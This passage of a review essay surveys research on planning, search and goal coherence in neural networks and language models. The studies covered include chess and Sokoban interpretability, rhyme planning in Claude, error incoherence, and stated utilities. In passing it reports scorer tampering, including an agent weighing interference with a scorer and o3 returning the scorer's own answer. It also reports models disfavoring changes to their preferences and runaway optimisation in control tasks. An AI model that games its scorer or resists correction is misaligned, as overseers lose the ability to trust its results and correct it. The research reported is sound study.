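This look-ahead covers the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The experiments didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, which it would have to do to count as searching. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

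The results probably overstate how much the network plans in an ordinary game. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. Leela's network had also learned from the results of an earlier model's search, so it may have absorbed part of a search procedure that people programmed. Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move is left with only a small probability, and attributes the failures to learned priors that override look-ahead.

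### Planning in a network trained without a planner

Turner's argument about reward concerned model-free training, but a network trained this way can still learn to predict the consequences of its actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a network that does so in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

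The researchers trained a probe to predict from the network's activations, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some levels the network first traced a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, giving the network extra time to compute, its plans improved.

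To check that the network was using these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then changed the network's activations to represent the agent never stepping on the short route and starting along the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. Similar changes to the network's plans for pushing boxes worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

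This result is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than the chess result is. The plans cover most of a level, the network revises them when they fail, and it made sensible plans for levels with more boxes than those it had trained on. A pure collection of habits wouldn't do this. But in Sokoban, the agent has nothing more to gain once all four boxes are on their targets. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

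### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, it often chooses a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line. Language models produce text one token at a time, so it could instead have improvised until it needed the rhyme. They analysed the model through features, which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to a recognizable concept or word.

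The model completed a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it" with a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features and strengthened one for "green", the probability of the last word changed. The same intervention at any other point had no effect.

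The model was therefore preparing for a word several words ahead and had more than one candidate. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They can't say whether the model improvised in the other poems or their tools missed the plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, but don't estimate how common those mechanisms are.

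Other language models may not plan in the same way. Ma and Rui tested more than ten model sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families in *Where's the Plan?*. In all three families, their probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal got stronger with model size. But when they intervened on that information, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so a stronger signal in larger models is weak evidence that planning grows with scale.

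### Search in writing

A model that reasons in writing can spread its search over many passes, because each new token depends on the text so far. It can write down a plan, look for flaws and try another. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which learned to correct itself in its written reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning. One agent in the Hugging Face attack considered whether interfering with the scorer was worth the risk and decided against it. Whatever happened inside each pass, the agent compared plans by their expected results.

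Agent loops add further search. The claim that networks do little internal search may therefore be true of a single pass but not of the system that developers release. The critics' stronger remaining claim concerns consistency, since a system can compare many plans without pushing anything to an extreme if it judges them by a different standard each time.

### Whether failures follow a pattern

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested consistency by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their errors into two parts:

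error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The paper calls variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0. Suppose a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. By the Brier score, one of the paper's error measures, its bias² is 0.48 and its variance is 0.72, so its incoherence is 60%.

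Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because models think longer about hard questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but noticeably more incoherent.

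Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or fell, though that trend is noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

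Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their measure of incoherence is weaker evidence for this than it seems. An agent that does its job properly in 90% of runs and cheats in exactly the same way in the other 10% has an incoherence of 90% by the Brier score, although its misbehaviour never varies. Its incoherence would be low only if it misbehaved in nearly every run.

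Their tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training objectives weren't meaningfully misspecified. Edge instantiation concerns cases where the objective is wrong. In those cases, they worry that the error in the objective would come to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. The paper therefore gives critics evidence that current models are poor maximizers, but it doesn't contradict defenders who expect a bad proxy to do more harm as models get better at pursuing it.

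Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, though this is rarely possible for an agent whose actions can't be undone. Larger reasoning budgets also slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

### Whether stated preferences are coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the reverse. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders. Then they fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

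P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' answers produced them in under 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

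These findings avoid the objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because one fixed function had to predict choices that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. But the method favours coherence, partly because the models had to choose one of two options and couldn't report having no preference. The researchers also combined answers from both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent, which hides the fact that its choices depend on the order. And a model could rank outcomes consistently because it learned consistent opinions from its training text. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains why larger models' preferences resemble one another.

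One of their results counts against consistent pursuit of a goal. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to, and this curve fitted larger models better. If a sum n months away is worth 1/(1 + n) of its face value, an agent prefers $1,000 today to $1,500 in a month, which is worth $750 to it now. But it prefers $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because the first is worth $107 now and the second $77. The agent therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, but takes the smaller one when it becomes available.

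A coherent ranking also isn't necessarily dangerous. The larger models in the study ranked outcomes lower if those outcomes gave an AI coercive power. They also disfavored changes to their own preferences, but the researchers say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

### Losing control of a simple target

Pushing a quantity far past its target may not require a maximizer. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple control tasks in which too much was as bad as too little. In one task, a level drifted up or down at random, and at each of 100 steps the model chose how much to add. The model earned 1 point for every unit it added. If the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. In a harder version, the model had to control two levels at once.

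The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, and in some trials for all 100. In other trials they began to push one quantity higher and higher or to neglect one of their objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures were not random and resembled the behavior of a runaway optimizer.

A real maximizer of the total score would have stopped, because at 20 units above the target, adding 5 more earns 5 points once but increases the penalty by 50 points at every step until the level comes down. The models seem to have been pursuing one part of the score or copying their own earlier moves, and the researchers acknowledge that repetition may explain the runaway cases. They classified the failures by hand from 10 trials per model, and both models were small even by 2025 standards, so it isn't clear whether stronger models do the same.

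The experiment is still a counterexample to the idea that only maximizers go to extremes. But a system that merely repeats itself would be fairly easy to stop, because it wouldn't look for a way around an obstacle.

### Why the results seem to conflict

These studies test different properties, and a system can have one without the others. A shop's price list ranks everything on it consistently but does nothing. A bottle cap produces the same result every time without searching. The Sokoban network searches, but only for ways to push boxes. The maximizer in the smile argument has to rank outcomes stably, search through plans, and reliably carry out the best one, and no study has tested a single model for all three.

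Mazeika and colleagues find more coherence in larger models partly because they ask short questions and average over many answers. Hägele and colleagues measure the variation that such averaging removes. Both find that larger models are more consistent on easy questions, where the two studies overlap most. The results are less clear on open questions. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different answer in nearly every sample, which doesn't look like a settled preference about its own survival.

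*BioBlue* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other more directly. *BioBlue* reports structured failures in long tasks, while *The Hot Mess of AI* reports growing randomness. A model could behave like a runaway optimizer in three trials out of ten, starting at a different step each time, and its behavior across all ten trials would then have high variance.

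Inconsistency protects against long plans more than short ones. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing track of its goal at each step, it completes a 100-step plan only 37% of the time but a two-step plan 98% of the time. o3 needed only one short piece of code to return the scorer's own answer. A rare failure is also likely to happen somewhere when many copies are running. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of trying something harmful, about ten of them will.
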